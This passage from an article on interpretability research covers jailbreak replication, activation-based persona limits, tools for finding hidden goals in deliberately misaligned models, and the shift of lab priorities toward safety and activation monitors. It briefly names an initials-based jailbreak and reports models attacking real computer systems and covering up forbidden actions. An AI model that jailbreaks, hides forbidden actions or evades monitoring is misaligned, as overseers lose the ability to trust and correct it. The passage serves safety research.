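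There is even less work on replicating the jailbreak result. To repeat the "BOMB" case, researchers would need an open model that refuses the plain request but complies when the initials trick is used. Jailbreaks in open models have been studied by other methods. Chanin and colleagues present a demonstration of Llama 70B in which Anthropic researchers limit how far the model's activations can drift from its usual assistant persona, and the limited version gives fewer jailbroken answers. The demonstration shows a way to prevent some jailbreaks but doesn't explain how a particular one works.

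Hidden goals are the hardest case, because someone must first train a model to have one, and the goal may not show in any single word. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a direction, for example to find out why the model made a certain suggestion, and circuit-tracer has been able to do this since February 2026. Anthropic has been working on the problem with a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In one test, AI agents with this tool were better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

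The shortage of capable models explains only part of the gap. For names and refusals, suitable open models with transcoders have existed since around the start of the year. Work on these is more likely held up because labelling is done by hand and fewer people now see complete circuits as the best use of their time.

### A change of priorities

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them. The team released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

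Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand a model's mechanisms fully by splitting the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Circuit tracing came out of that work. The team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

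Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the graphs. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. Lindsey also writes that the decline of readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

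Anthropic's recent releases for open models reflect the change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their code and trained versions for several popular models in May 2026. In October, Anthropic released the J++ lens and demonstrated it on Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens uses a linear map for each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. A lens like this might show that a model represents "Texas" at some point between reading "Dallas" and answering "Austin", but it would not show which features produced that representation or how the model then used it.
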